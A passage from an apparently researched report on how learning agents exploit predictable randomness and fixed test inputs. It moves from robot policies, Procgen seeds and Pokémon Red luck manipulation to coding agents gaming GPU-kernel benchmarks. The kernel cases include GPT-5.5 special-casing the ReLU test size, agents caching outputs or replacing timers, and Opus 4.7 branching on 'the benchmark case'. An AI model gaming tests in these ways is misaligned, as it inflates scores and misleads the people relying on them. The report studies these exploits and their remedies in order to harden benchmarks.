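| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 76.5 | 36.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 6.6 |

The layout test both adds unfamiliar objects to the scene and moves the target. The added objects hardly affected RIPT-VLA, UniVLA or π0, and most of their drop in success came from moving the target. The models probably used the camera images to recognise a familiar scene and then made the movement that went with it. None of them was replaying movements without using the images at all, because success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras.

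Most of these policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reward, so they weren't exploiting a score. They copied a regularity that the demonstrations shared with the test. One exception, RIPT-VLA, also trained with reinforcement learning, but its results are almost identical to those of OpenVLA-OFT, so that training evidently didn't remove the problem.

More varied demonstrations helped, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful attempts with changed scenes, and its overall score on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, from 68.7% to 77.6% with changed layouts, and from 21.7% to only 30.3% with a changed starting pose. The same software produced the new training scenes and the test scenes, so the gains may be smaller for kinds of change it doesn't produce.

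Models have improved since then. *APT* (2026) reports 80.1% on changed layouts and 63.1% on changed starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% on changed starting poses and 87.8% overall, so the starting pose looks solved on this benchmark. But *ΔWAM* states that its method doesn't by itself solve large rearrangements of the objects.

### Fresh levels and held-out seeds

If a program can already generate levels, using more of them takes little extra work. Cobbe and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for the same number of steps whether they had 100 levels or an unlimited supply. But more levels give the agent a harder problem to learn. A small network solved 99.5% of 100 familiar levels but only about 90% when every level was new, and in Procgen a network of the same kind almost completely failed to learn. Larger networks did better, but they need more computing power.

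Finding out how many levels a game needs takes more computing time, because each number tested requires a separate training run. One standard run on one Procgen game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, or 384 hours for all 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed set of 500 training levels for research that compares learning methods. They chose 500 because it is close to the point where agents begin to generalise, so most agents still memorise a good deal. When the goal is the best possible agent, it is better to train on as many levels as the generator can supply.

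The simplest way to prevent memorisation is to draw a fresh seed for every episode. In the unlimited version of CoinRun, an agent played about 2 million different levels, drawn from about 4.3 billion possible seeds. The chance that it had already seen any particular test level was about 0.05%. Even the training score is then a fair measure of how the agent does on new levels, because nearly every level is new when the agent plays it.

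Fresh seeds aren't always available. Sonic has a limited number of hand-made levels, and robot demonstrations take time to record. Held-out seeds or levels still measure how much the agent has memorised. They also make the PEGASUS formula practical. Once trained, an agent counts as a single policy, however large its network, so 185 held-out seeds are enough to estimate its average return to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The 10,000 test episodes behind each CoinRun figure give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points.

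Choosing the best of several finished agents on the same held-out seeds requires only modestly more seeds than testing one agent. For 1,000 candidates, the formula gives 530. But the formula assumes that no candidate depends on the test results. If developers keep adjusting an agent in response to its test score, or if training can reach the test seeds, the held-out set gradually becomes another training set.

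An extreme example comes from digital evolution, where a researcher named Ofria wanted to stop his simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating. Varying the inputs helped, but the organisms then sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed the test by luck.

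Even if nobody misuses held-out seeds, they produce levels with the same shortcuts as the training levels, because both sets come from the same generator. The best CoinRun agents solved 98% of new levels, and all of those levels had the coin at the right-hand end. The weakness appeared only when researchers changed the generator to put the coin somewhere else.

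## Steering the random number generator with ordinary moves

In some games, the player's moves change the random numbers that come next, so a player can get a favourable result by pressing ordinary buttons in the right order or at the right time. Players call this luck manipulation. An agent that only memorises levels, by contrast, has to accept whatever each seed produces. Luck manipulation is well documented in the Game Boy games Pokémon Red and Blue, and an agent trained on Pokémon Red appears to have used it in 2023.

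### The generator in Pokémon Red

Glitch City's *Luck manipulation (Generation I)*, a guide by Pokémon players, explains that the generator uses a hardware counter in the console that goes up 16,384 times a second and returns to 0 after 255. The game also keeps two bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Once per frame, and whenever it needs a random number, the game adds the counter's value to the first byte and subtracts it from the second.

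When the player takes a step in tall grass, a wild Pokémon appears if the first byte is below the area's encounter rate. The second byte determines its species and level.

The player affects these numbers through timing. When the character takes a step, the game draws a new row or column of the map, which delays that frame's reading of the counter by about 8 counts. The number of other characters on the screen also changes the delay.

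Suppose the encounter rate is 25, the first byte is 235 and the counter is at 40. The total is 275, which wraps around to 19. That is below 25, so a step in the grass triggers a Pokémon encounter. If the game reads the counter 8 counts later, the total is 283, which wraps around to 27, and nothing appears. Each new value is computed from the last, so the difference also affects later random events.

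Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, rely on this. They save the game and restart the console, which sets both bytes to zero and the counter to a fixed value, then follow a prepared list of inputs. They find most of these lists by computer search. Much of the timing doesn't require fast reflexes, because a button held down early takes effect on the first frame the game accepts it.

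A list can even guarantee a catch, because the game determines whether a ball works only after announcing the throw. The hardest part is closing a text box within a four-frame window. Players press A and then B, which gives them two chances and effectively doubles the window.

MrWint, a contributor to the speedrunning site TASVideos, wrote a program that played through Pokémon Blue in about 37 minutes of game time. Almost every decision changes the number of processor cycles and therefore the counter readings. He found the results hard to predict, so his program tried different inputs until it got the random outcomes it needed. This took about 65 million retries and 80 hours of computing.

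### The odd path from Pallet Town

The programmer Peter Whidden presented his Pokémon Red agent in the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The agent pressed the usual buttons in an emulator, with 40 games running at once. It earned rewards for seeing new screens and for the total level of the Pokémon in its party, so every catch earned an immediate reward.

Whidden noticed that the agent always took the same strange route from Pallet Town, where the game begins, to its first wild Pokémon. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, this exact series of inputs guaranteed that the agent would catch the Pokémon with a single ball.

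*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-authored, describes how ordinary moves can affect the game's random number generator. Wild encounters and critical hits look random, but the player's input influences the generator, so if the player behaves deterministically, so does the game. According to the paper, this "could potentially be leveraged" by trained agents, for example to find a strong Pokémon and catch it on the first try. That passage does not claim that the paper's own agents did so, which leaves Whidden's agent as the one observed case.

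Steering the random number generator is easier for an agent than for a human speedrunner. In the environment Pleines and colleagues built, each action holds a button for 8 frames and releases it for 16, so the agent makes one decision every 24 frames. The software handles the timing, so the agent cannot press a button a frame late and only has to choose the right buttons.

The starting point also repeats. *The Environment*, by drubinstein, describes a successor project that starts every game just after the player delivers a parcel early in the story, partly to match Whidden's video. If the software loads the same saved state each time, the two bytes and the counter start with the same values.

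The evidence suggests but does not prove that Whidden's agent learned the route because of the catch. In a deterministic game, repeating the same route always gives the same result, so the agent could have settled on this one for another reason and made the catch by luck. The route's strangeness and the reward for catching Pokémon make that less likely. A good test would be to train new agents with the counter set to a random value at the start of each game. If the catch was the reason for the odd route, those agents should not learn it.

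A route that guarantees a catch in PyBoy, the emulator the successor project uses, could fail in other emulators or on a real Game Boy. Glitch City lists only three emulators that reproduce the hardware counter properly, and PyBoy is not one of them.

### How reward alone finds a lucky route

GamesRadar compares the agent's discovery to the skill that speedrunners spend years developing, but making it did not require knowing that the game had a random number generator.

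Suppose a route from the starting point to the first wild Pokémon has a probability p of ending in a catch with the first ball. If an agent tries K different routes and their results are independent, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The table uses illustrative values, since the real probability in Whidden's set-up is unknown.

| Chance that one route works | 10 routes | 40 routes | 400 routes |
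|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | 98.5% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 33.0% |

With 40 games running at once and a 10% chance per route, a single round of training would almost certainly include a lucky route, provided the 40 routes differed.

Training then makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. If the catch were truly random, the lucky route would work only one time in ten on later attempts. Its average score would fall back to that of every other route, and training would not favor it for long. In the deterministic game, the route works every time, so training keeps strengthening it.

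The agent usually draws its actions at random, so it also has to learn to repeat the same ones consistently. If a route takes 40 decisions and the agent makes the right one 90% of the time, it completes the route in only 1.5% of attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds in 96%. One wrong step can change every random number that follows, so training can favor consistency even in moves that look pointless. Many methods counteract this with an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for staying unpredictable. Pleines and colleagues left it out because it made no significant difference to their results.

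An agent can also find several lucky events in a row in fewer attempts than their combined odds suggest. Three independent events with a 10% chance each will all happen about once in 1,000 attempts. But an agent that has found moves that produce the first event can repeat them and search for the second from there. It needs about 10 attempts per event, or 30 in all.

### Working out the generator's state

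Choosing a lucky sequence requires only repeated trials. A more capable player could work out the generator's state from what happens in the game and use it to predict events in a game it has never played.

Pokémon players do a rough version of this by hand. The game adds the counter to one byte and subtracts it from the other, so the sum of the two changes slowly. Because of how the game handles carries, the sum falls by about half a unit per frame while the player walks around and rises by about half a unit per frame in battle. The species that just appeared indicates the approximate value of the second byte, and the first must have been below the encounter rate, so the player can estimate the sum and wait for a better one. Changing it by 60 takes about two seconds.

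If the encounter rate is 25 and the sum is 100, the second byte must be between 76 and 100 at the next encounter. This rules out most of the possible Pokémon without requiring exact timing.

Players of NetHack, a dungeon game in which chance affects nearly everything, have recovered the exact state of its random number generator. pellsson's *SWAGGINZZZ* describes a program that did this on a public server. The server's version used a 32-bit seed, so there were about 4.3 billion possible games. The team played a tourist because that character starts with many random items, including 1 to 1,000 gold pieces and a camera with a random number of charges. They generated the starting inventory for every seed and stored the results in a sorted table of about 100 gigabytes. Finding the seed from an inventory then took at most 32 lookups.

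The program also steered the generator by walking into walls, which used up a random number but no game time, until a desired event was next. It first tested each plan in a copy of the game, and if the plan failed, it advanced the generator by one number and tried again. A human played for six minutes to reach a suitable fountain, and the program then won the game in about one minute. The developers wrote its rules by hand, so it is not a trained agent.

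### Transformers that predict random numbers

Neural networks can learn to infer a generator's state, at least for small or simple generators. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* trained models on linear congruential generators, which calculate each number as

x′ = (ax + c) mod m.

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence starting from 0 is 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9. Even and odd numbers alternate. The remainders after division by 4 repeat the pattern 0, 3, 2, 1, and those after division by 8 repeat every eight numbers. In general, when m is a power of two and the generator has its longest possible cycle, the last k bits repeat every 2ᵏ numbers.

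The researchers found that their models use this pattern. A model looks back 2ᵏ numbers, copies the last k bits of that number, and works out the remaining bits from other earlier numbers. Its accuracy therefore jumps each time the visible sequence reaches a power of two in length.

In all the tests below, the models had never seen the constants a and c. The last three rows come from Tao and Barkeshli, who studied generators that hide or scramble part of the state.

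| Generator | Numbers seen first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential, known modulus of 2³² | up to 512 | 100% in one of five models |
| Linear congruential, unfamiliar modulus up to 2¹⁶ | up to 512 | at least 60% |
| Linear congruential, 16-bit state, only the top bit visible | about 256 | 95% |
| Four types of generator mixed together, 16-bit state | 512 | over 90% |
| Permuted congruential, 22-bit state | about 1,024 | at least 90% |

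When the modulus is 16 times as large, the sequence a model needs is twice as long for plain linear congruential generators and four times as long for permuted ones. Larger generators are also harder to train on. With a 20-bit permuted generator, a model trained from scratch reached only 4% accuracy at the 640th number. Tao and Barkeshli solved this by starting from a model that had already learned a smaller generator.

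Conventional code-breaking is far ahead of learned prediction for NumPy's default generator. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack by Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage that needs only 64 outputs, although it can take 20,000 hours of processor time and requires the attacker to know the multiplier. An agent that can write and run programs could in principle use a published attack instead of learning to predict the numbers.

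These experiments do not show that a game-playing agent would learn to do this. The models saw the generator's outputs in order, and their training corrected every prediction. A game agent sees only the consequences of some of the numbers, and the generator may advance many times between them. The result with a single visible bit suggests that limiting what the model sees of each output is not enough protection alone, but the model in that test still saw one bit from every step.

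Pokémon Red's two bytes and counter have 2²⁴ possible combinations, not many more than the largest permuted generator in the table has. The irregular delays would make their values harder to predict. There is no documented case of a reward-trained agent inferring a game's generator state from the events it sees.

### Reading or resetting the generator

According to pellsson, a player running NetHack locally can read the seed from memory instead of inferring it. The speedrunners ais523 and dwangoAC chose a good starting seed by setting the computer's clock before launching the game. Restarting a Game Boy to clear the two bytes is another form of resetting.

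There is no documented case of a trained game-playing agent doing any of this, and most have no way to. Pleines and colleagues' agents could press only one of seven buttons at a time, none of which restarts the game. Access to the generator is a more serious concern when an agent's code runs in the same process, which the section on seed hygiene covers.

### What each remedy stops

Defences that work against a memorised lucky sequence may not prevent a player from working out the generator's state, and vice versa.

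| Remedy | Against a memorised lucky sequence | Against working out the state |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay or counter value at the start | Works if there are many possible starts | Little effect |
| Random delays during play | Works if they change the game's timing | Makes it harder |
| Reseeding during play | Works for events after the reseeding | Works if it happens often enough |
| Stronger generator with a large random seed | No effect if the seed stays the same | Works |

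The simplest change is to randomize the start. PyBoy's Pokemon Pinball wrapper, a tool for running another Game Boy game, can set the hardware counter to a random value whenever the game resets. A route that depends on one particular starting value will then usually fail.

But the agent can still look for a route that works from an unusually large share of the starts. Suppose each route has a 10% chance of working from any given start, and the agent tries 1,000 routes. With 31 possible starts, the best route will probably work from nine or ten of them, or about 30%. With 256 starts, the best will probably work from about 16%. As the number of starts grows, the best route's success rate falls toward the 10% average. These figures are illustrative and assume that the agent cannot tell the starts apart. If it can, for example from the way the townspeople move, it can learn a separate route for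 each start.

In an extreme case, a fixed list of moves can work for every random seed. Set Side B's *Beating Pokemon Platinum Comprehensively* describes how the player MartSnack built one sequence of button presses that finishes Pokémon Platinum on any of its more than four billion seeds. MartSnack kept bringing the possible games back into step so that none went off course. No trained agent has done anything similar.

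Random delays during play are harder to plan around, because the agent cannot predict them. Sticky actions have a similar effect. In Pokémon Red, however, the game ignores input on many frames, so a button press delayed by a frame or two may take effect at the same moment as one on time. The delays have to be long enough to change when the character moves.

Reseeding replaces the generator's state with fresh randomness during the game. NetHackWiki's *Random number generator* explains that a public NetHack server introduced reseeding after a player called Adeon recovered a game's seed in 2009 and used it to get unlimited wishes. The server had been seeding games with the time in seconds. It switched to unpredictable seeds from the operating system and began to reseed games periodically, so that players were unlikely to see enough random events to work out the state before it changed.

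The later run by pellsson's team, on a newer version of NetHack, shows why both changes matter. An unpredictable seed did not stop them, because they had a table of every possible seed. Their program then predicted events correctly for the rest of the game, so periodic reseeding cannot have been active. The first reseeding would have made the program's copy of the game stop matching the server's.

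The NetHack Learning Environment, which researchers use to train agents on the game, makes periodic reseeding optional. It is off by default when a researcher sets the seeds, because reseeding stops the same seeds and actions from reproducing an episode. Researchers therefore have to choose between repeatable experiments and protection against luck manipulation. They can turn reseeding off when looking for bugs and on when measuring skill.

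A stronger generator with a larger seed makes it much harder to work out the state. With 64-bit seeds, the NetHack team's 100-gigabyte table would grow by a factor of about four billion, to more than 400 million terabytes. But if every episode starts from the same seed, a lucky route still works every time, even if nobody can predict the generator. The probability of finding a lucky route is still 1 − (1 − p)^K, because the agent learns from the result of each route and never has to predict a number.

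## Coding agents and predictable test inputs

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs, and automatic tests often determine its score. A typical test runs the agent's program on randomly generated inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted program. The Pokémon Red agent had to find its lucky route by trial and error, but a coding agent can often read in the task description how the inputs are generated, and then write a program that works only on inputs of that kind.

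The best-documented cases involve GPU kernels, small programs that do neural networks' arithmetic on graphics processors. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so the tests reward speed as well as correct answers.

### How KernelBench tests a kernel

Stanford researchers released KernelBench in 2025. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. For each task, the language model gets a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard Python library for neural networks, and has to write a faster kernel that computes the same thing. The test then works like this:

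1. A short function fills arrays of a fixed size with random numbers from a fixed distribution.
2. The reference and the new kernel both run on these arrays.
3. The kernel passes if each number in its output is close enough to the reference.
4. A timer measures repeated runs of both programs. The score is the reference's time divided by the kernel's time.

By default, "close enough" in step 3 means

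|output − reference| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |reference|.

Some tolerance is necessary because computers round their results, and a fast kernel may add the same numbers in a different order.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt includes the function from step 1. The model therefore has the size of the arrays and the range of the numbers before it writes any code. It doesn't have the numbers themselves, but most of the exploits below work without them.

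### Answers that hardly vary

Some tasks ask for one average over a huge array, and that average is nearly the same for every random input. Suppose a task asks for the mean squared difference between two arrays, each with 32,768 × 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1. The squared difference for each pair of numbers averages 1/6, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With over a billion pairs, the mean typically differs from 1/6 by only 0.2/32,768, or about 0.000006. The tolerance is about 0.00012, so a kernel that returns 1/6 without reading the arrays will practically always pass.

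This exploit is one of 15 for KernelBench that Zhong, Segal and colleagues collected from public reports in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026). People had demonstrated it on three loss functions, which measure a network's error. A less crude version averages a small part of the data. In the example above, averaging 1% of the pairs would give an acceptable answer about 95% of the time.

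Averaging can also hide ordinary mistakes. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote a kernel for a loss function that compares a billion predictions with 32,768 targets. The kernel matched predictions with the wrong targets, but it used each target equally often, so its average differed from the correct one by only about 0.00001. It passed, with a reported 8.3-fold speed-up. The result doesn't show whether this was a shortcut or a bug.

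In other tasks, the correct numbers are much smaller than the tolerance. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. KernelBench tests it on rows of 393,216 numbers, so each fraction is about 0.0000025, or one fortieth of the tolerance, and an array of zeros would pass. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found that one Softmax kernel passed the test despite skipping half of its outputs, and another passed despite storing every value one place too far to the right. They were auditing the test, and do not say that an agent wrote these kernels to exploit it.

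A stricter tolerance would reject good kernels. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix multiplication for one task, and it failed because of rounding. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the drop to rounding in long sums.

Repairing the tasks is better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dropped 43 tasks when it used KernelBench, some because their outputs barely changed from seed to seed. The benchmark's creators at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab then rewrote tasks whose steps cancelled each other out and replaced those they couldn't fix, according to their update, *KernelBench v0.1*.

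Zhang and colleagues found three tasks in which the correct answer is zero for every possible input. GPT-5.5 returned zeros and reported speed-ups of 34, 71 and 235 times. No choice of test inputs could have caught this, because the answer was right. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks from their scores.

### Steps that the inputs never need

A kernel can also skip work that makes no difference on the test's inputs. One KernelBench task is to compute running products along rows of 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1. After about 150 numbers, the product is too small for the computer to represent, so it rounds to zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that fills the output with zeros in advance and stops working on a row as soon as the product reaches zero. This kernel ran 4.3 times as fast as the reference.

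It seems too harsh to call this a hack, as Zhang and colleagues do, because zero times any finite number is zero, so the kernel is correct for every input that contains no infinities or invalid values. But the speed-up depends on the test inputs. If the numbers were close to 1, the product would stay above zero for much longer, and the kernel would have to do most of the work it now skips.

### Results saved from an earlier run

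A timer usually runs a program many times to average out noise. If every run uses the same input, the program can calculate the answer once and return a saved copy afterwards.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, saw agents do this on a benchmark of 235 tasks that NVIDIA drew from current AI models. The agents' programs calculated the result during the correctness check and stored it under the input's address in memory. When the same address came up during timing, they returned the stored result. The researchers recorded how often each exploit occurred:

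| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work where the timer doesn't measure it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a cached output | 67 | 1.6% |
| All flagged submissions | 589 | 14.5% |

Cached outputs made up about one in nine of the flagged submissions, a figure that excludes exploits the checks missed. Tampering with the timer or hiding work from it is a different kind of exploit, which would succeed even if the inputs were unpredictable.

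Caching also occurs outside GPU kernels. Shetty and Jain (2025) studied models that tried to speed up real software projects in a benchmark called GSO. Some of the models' patches stored the results of earlier calls, and others suited only the kind of data in the test. In 18% of attempts, the patch passed the correctness tests but an automated reviewer based on GPT-5 classified it as some kind of exploit.

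### A 374-fold speed-up for doing nothing

ReLU, one of the simplest operations in a neural network, replaces each negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. KernelBench tests it on a 4,096 by 393,216 array of random numbers between 0 and 1, none of which is negative, so the correct output is identical to the input.

GPT-5.5's program checked the size of the array. If it was exactly 4,096 by 393,216, the program returned the input unchanged. For any other size, it ran a proper ReLU kernel. The program passed the test with a reported 374-fold speed-up, the highest in the benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues made all the inputs negative, the program still returned them unchanged, although the correct output was all zeros.

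Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate. The code can't prove why the model wrote it, but an accident is hard to believe, because a model that had misunderstood ReLU would have had no reason to include a correct kernel for other sizes.

The reported speed was also physically impossible for a program that did the work. ReLU has to read and write 12.9 gigabytes for an array of this size. The H200 processor in these tests can move 4.8 terabytes a second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a real 374-fold speed-up, the reference program would have to take at least a second, but the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists about 7 milliseconds for ReLU on the older H100. The lab recommends this kind of check for any surprisingly fast kernel. The check needs no new test inputs, but it can't catch a shortcut that saves only a moderate amount of time.

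In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested kernels from seven models on four versions of each input: the original, three times as large, a hundredth as large, and with the sign reversed. In 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model had a kernel that passed on the original inputs and failed on another version. Not all of these failures were exploits. One kernel, for example, used a formula for the variance that loses accuracy when the numbers are large.

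The extra inputs lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up on single operations from 1.37 to 1.17 but made little difference on chains of operations. The paper's headline result, a fall from 1.43 to 0.88 over all tasks, comes mostly from a separate change that made the reference faster.

### Specialising without being told to

The ReLU program gave wrong answers, but a program can also be correct on every input and fast only on the inputs the test measures. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied how often this happens when a language model improves a program round by round.

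The experiment used 22 tasks for Apple's graphics processors, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Each task came with a slow but working program and a few test configurations, such as particular array sizes or moduli. In each round, a model received the best program so far, with its speed on every test configuration, and proposed a new version. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once on a configuration that had not been used in the search.

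The three models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Nobody asked them to exploit the test, and the instructions required programs that worked for any configuration. But the search kept whatever raised the score, just as the memoriser in the coin-flip game kept any guess that earned another point.

In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the tested configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. The table gives an example of each kind of failure, with speeds relative to the original program.

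| Kind of failure | Cases | Example | Tested | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed: fast only on the tested configurations | 9 | GPT-5.5, Fourier transform | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| Gamed: wrong where the test never looked | 2 | Gemini, cryptographic lookup | 36.5× | Wrong answer |
| Overfit to the test's data | 3 | Gemini, sorting numbers into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Benign: no room for improvement | 2 | Opus, wave simulation | 1.26× | 1.00× |

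Eleven of the 16 failures therefore count as gamed, three as overfit and two as benign. In the benign cases, the original program already ran at nearly the hardware's top speed on the held-out configuration.

Opus 4.7 wrote a typical gamed program for a task that involved polynomials of different degrees. All the tested configurations had degree 2. In the fourth round, the model added a special branch for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case". The final program was eight times as fast as the original on the tested configurations but 10% slower on the held-out one, which had degree 3. The program complied with the instruction not to fix such values in advance, since it read the degree while running and then branched on it.

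The overfit programs had no special-case branches. In the bucket task, Gemini's method relied on the test data's even spread over the buckets. The held-out data put many numbers into a few buckets, where they had to queue.

Gallego also describes a fourth kind of gaming, which the held-out test did not catch. Three task descriptions had named the held-out configuration by mistake, and in four runs the winning program had a branch written for it. All four passed, so they are not among the 16 failures. Gallego then repeated the three tasks with and without the leaked information. Without it, the branches that depended on it disappeared. In one task, the speed of GPT-5.5's program on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original. But across all nine pairs of runs, seven programs passed with the leak and eight without, so the leak often made no difference to the result.

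"Gaming" is a strong word for some of this. Programmers routinely tune kernels for the sizes they expect, and users often want a program with a fast path for common cases. The objection to these programs is that the agents were told to write general ones, and the score made it look as if they had.

The 30% figure is also rough, because the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 44% if the 53 runs were independent. All the runs used one type of chip, and each model usually had only one attempt per task. An AI model classified the failures under written rules, and a second AI grader that hadn't seen the results agreed in 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated the polynomial task with Opus 4.7, the new program had no branch for degree 2, but it was again about 11% slower than the original on the held-out configuration.

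### How much a few configurations can certify

The same kind of argument that gave the number of seeds for PEGASUS applies to these searches. Suppose the search receives k bits of feedback in total. It can then have produced at most 2^(k+1) different programs, including the original, because its next proposal depends only on the feedback so far (and on random choices unrelated to the test). Gallego shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − β, the final program's true average score is no more than

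r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

below its measured score. Here N is the number of randomly drawn test configurations and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores.

With ten rounds, three configurations and 95% confidence, r is 1.33B even if the search learns only one bit per round, whether each proposal won. This is more than the whole range of scores, so the measured score guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. But the models saw detailed speed figures, which raises that number to about 67,000.

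This is a worst case, and 37 of the 53 gains carried over. But it explains why a score on one configuration held out from the search can be more informative than many rounds of scores on the same three.

### More inputs or different ones

Testing on more random inputs helps catch programs that fail occasionally. Martínez and Sorensen report that the developers of CUDA-L1, a system that trains models to write kernels, check each kernel on 1,000 random inputs. A kernel that fails on one input in 100 has a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000. If it fails on one in 1,000, the chance is 37%. But GPT-5.5's ReLU program would pass every time if all 1,000 inputs came from the same positive range and had the same size. A single input with negative numbers would make it fail.

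Changing the distribution is therefore more useful than drawing more numbers from the same one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, reversing the sign of the inputs caught the most failures. The KernelBench update offers an optional mixture of distributions. Some of these produce only positive numbers, so one draw from the mixture may not be enough.

After their four-way test, Zhang and colleagues had two AI judges inspect the 453 kernels that were still faster than the reference. Both judges flagged six, and a manual review confirmed four as hacks, including the running-product and wrong-target kernels. One judge alone flagged another 42, mostly over unusual inputs or incorrect simplifications. The researchers also acknowledge that the test's four fixed transformations are easy to anticipate once public.

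Changing the size of the arrays would not have caught the ReLU program, because its shortcut applied only to the original size. Zhang and colleagues keep the sizes fixed partly because a kernel written for one size can be legitimately faster. GPT-5.5 produced one that handled exactly 64 channels and ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Gallego deliberately changes the size. Both choices are reasonable, since the goal in the first benchmark is the fastest kernel for a known job, and the goal in Gallego's is a program that works well in general.

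For general programs, the held-out test has to measure speed. All nine of Gallego's programs that were fast only on tested configurations gave correct answers on the held-out one, so a test of correctness alone would have passed them. Eight of the nine were slower than the original on the held-out configuration.

The held-out values must also be hard to guess. Models often wrote branches for powers of two, so tests at grid sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed programs that tests at 256 or 2,048 might have missed. A cryptographic standard is a poor source of held-out values because it may allow only a handful, and a model can write a branch for each. If the size could be any of 100,000 values, a few branches would almost never match.

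### Fresh inputs for every timed run

Lin and colleagues counter caching by copying the input to a new memory address before each timed run, which makes a result saved under the old address useless. They also check correctness several times with different random inputs, which catches programs that stop calculating after the first check. They don't report how effective each measure was on its own.

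A copy still contains the same numbers, so a program could recognise it by reading a few of them. New random numbers for every timed run would prevent this, provided the test also checks the outputs of those runs. Otherwise the program could return an old answer undetected. Lin and colleagues rely partly on an AI judge that reads the code to find these more elaborate caches.

### Keeping the test hidden

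Another option is to leave the test inputs and configuration out of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues did this and had the models write new kernels for the four confirmed hacks, none of the earlier exploits still worked. However, a model that doesn't know the array size can't optimise for it.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI processors, has 20 public and 80 hidden test cases for each operation, and its leaderboard uses both sets. If all 100 cases count equally, a kernel that works only on the public ones can still earn up to a fifth of the points for correctness and speed.

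### Using agents to repair the tests

Zhong and colleagues automated the search for exploits. One language model, the hacker, can read a test's code and tries to pass the test without doing the task. A second, the fixer, changes the test to block the exploit. A solver then checks that an honest solution still passes, and the process repeats. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

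Gemini 3 Flash served as both the hacker and the fixer. Zhong and colleagues then attacked the repaired tests with stronger models that couldn't see the code. On KernelBench, an attack counted as successful if it reported at least a 12-fold speed-up. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that an agent carries out on the command line.

| Measure | Original test | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: known exploits that succeed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% |
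| KernelBench: the model's own attacks that succeed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: the model's own attacks that succeed (Claude Opus 4.7) | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest solutions that pass (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench: known exploits that succeed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench: the model's own attacks that succeed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 39% | 17% |
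| Terminal-Bench: honest solutions that pass (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures include a later correction. The final test originally rejected every honest solution as well as the attacks. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference program as the solver. It never called the standard PyTorch function for loading a custom kernel, so it did not reveal that the fixers had blocked that function along with the exploits. In the eleventh round, the fixer noticed the mistake and narrowed the defence, but later rounds copied the broader version back from other tasks. After the fixer model relaxed two of the defences, honest solutions passed again and the attacks still failed.

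These results are stronger evidence about tampering than about predictable inputs. Eleven of the 15 known exploits attack the way KernelBench runs, times or compares programs, and only three depend on the statistics of the inputs. The KernelBench figures also come from a single task, the multiplication of two square matrices, where no constant answer would fall within the tolerance. The 0% therefore doesn't show that the repaired test would catch a kernel that always returns 1/6 for a mean squared difference.

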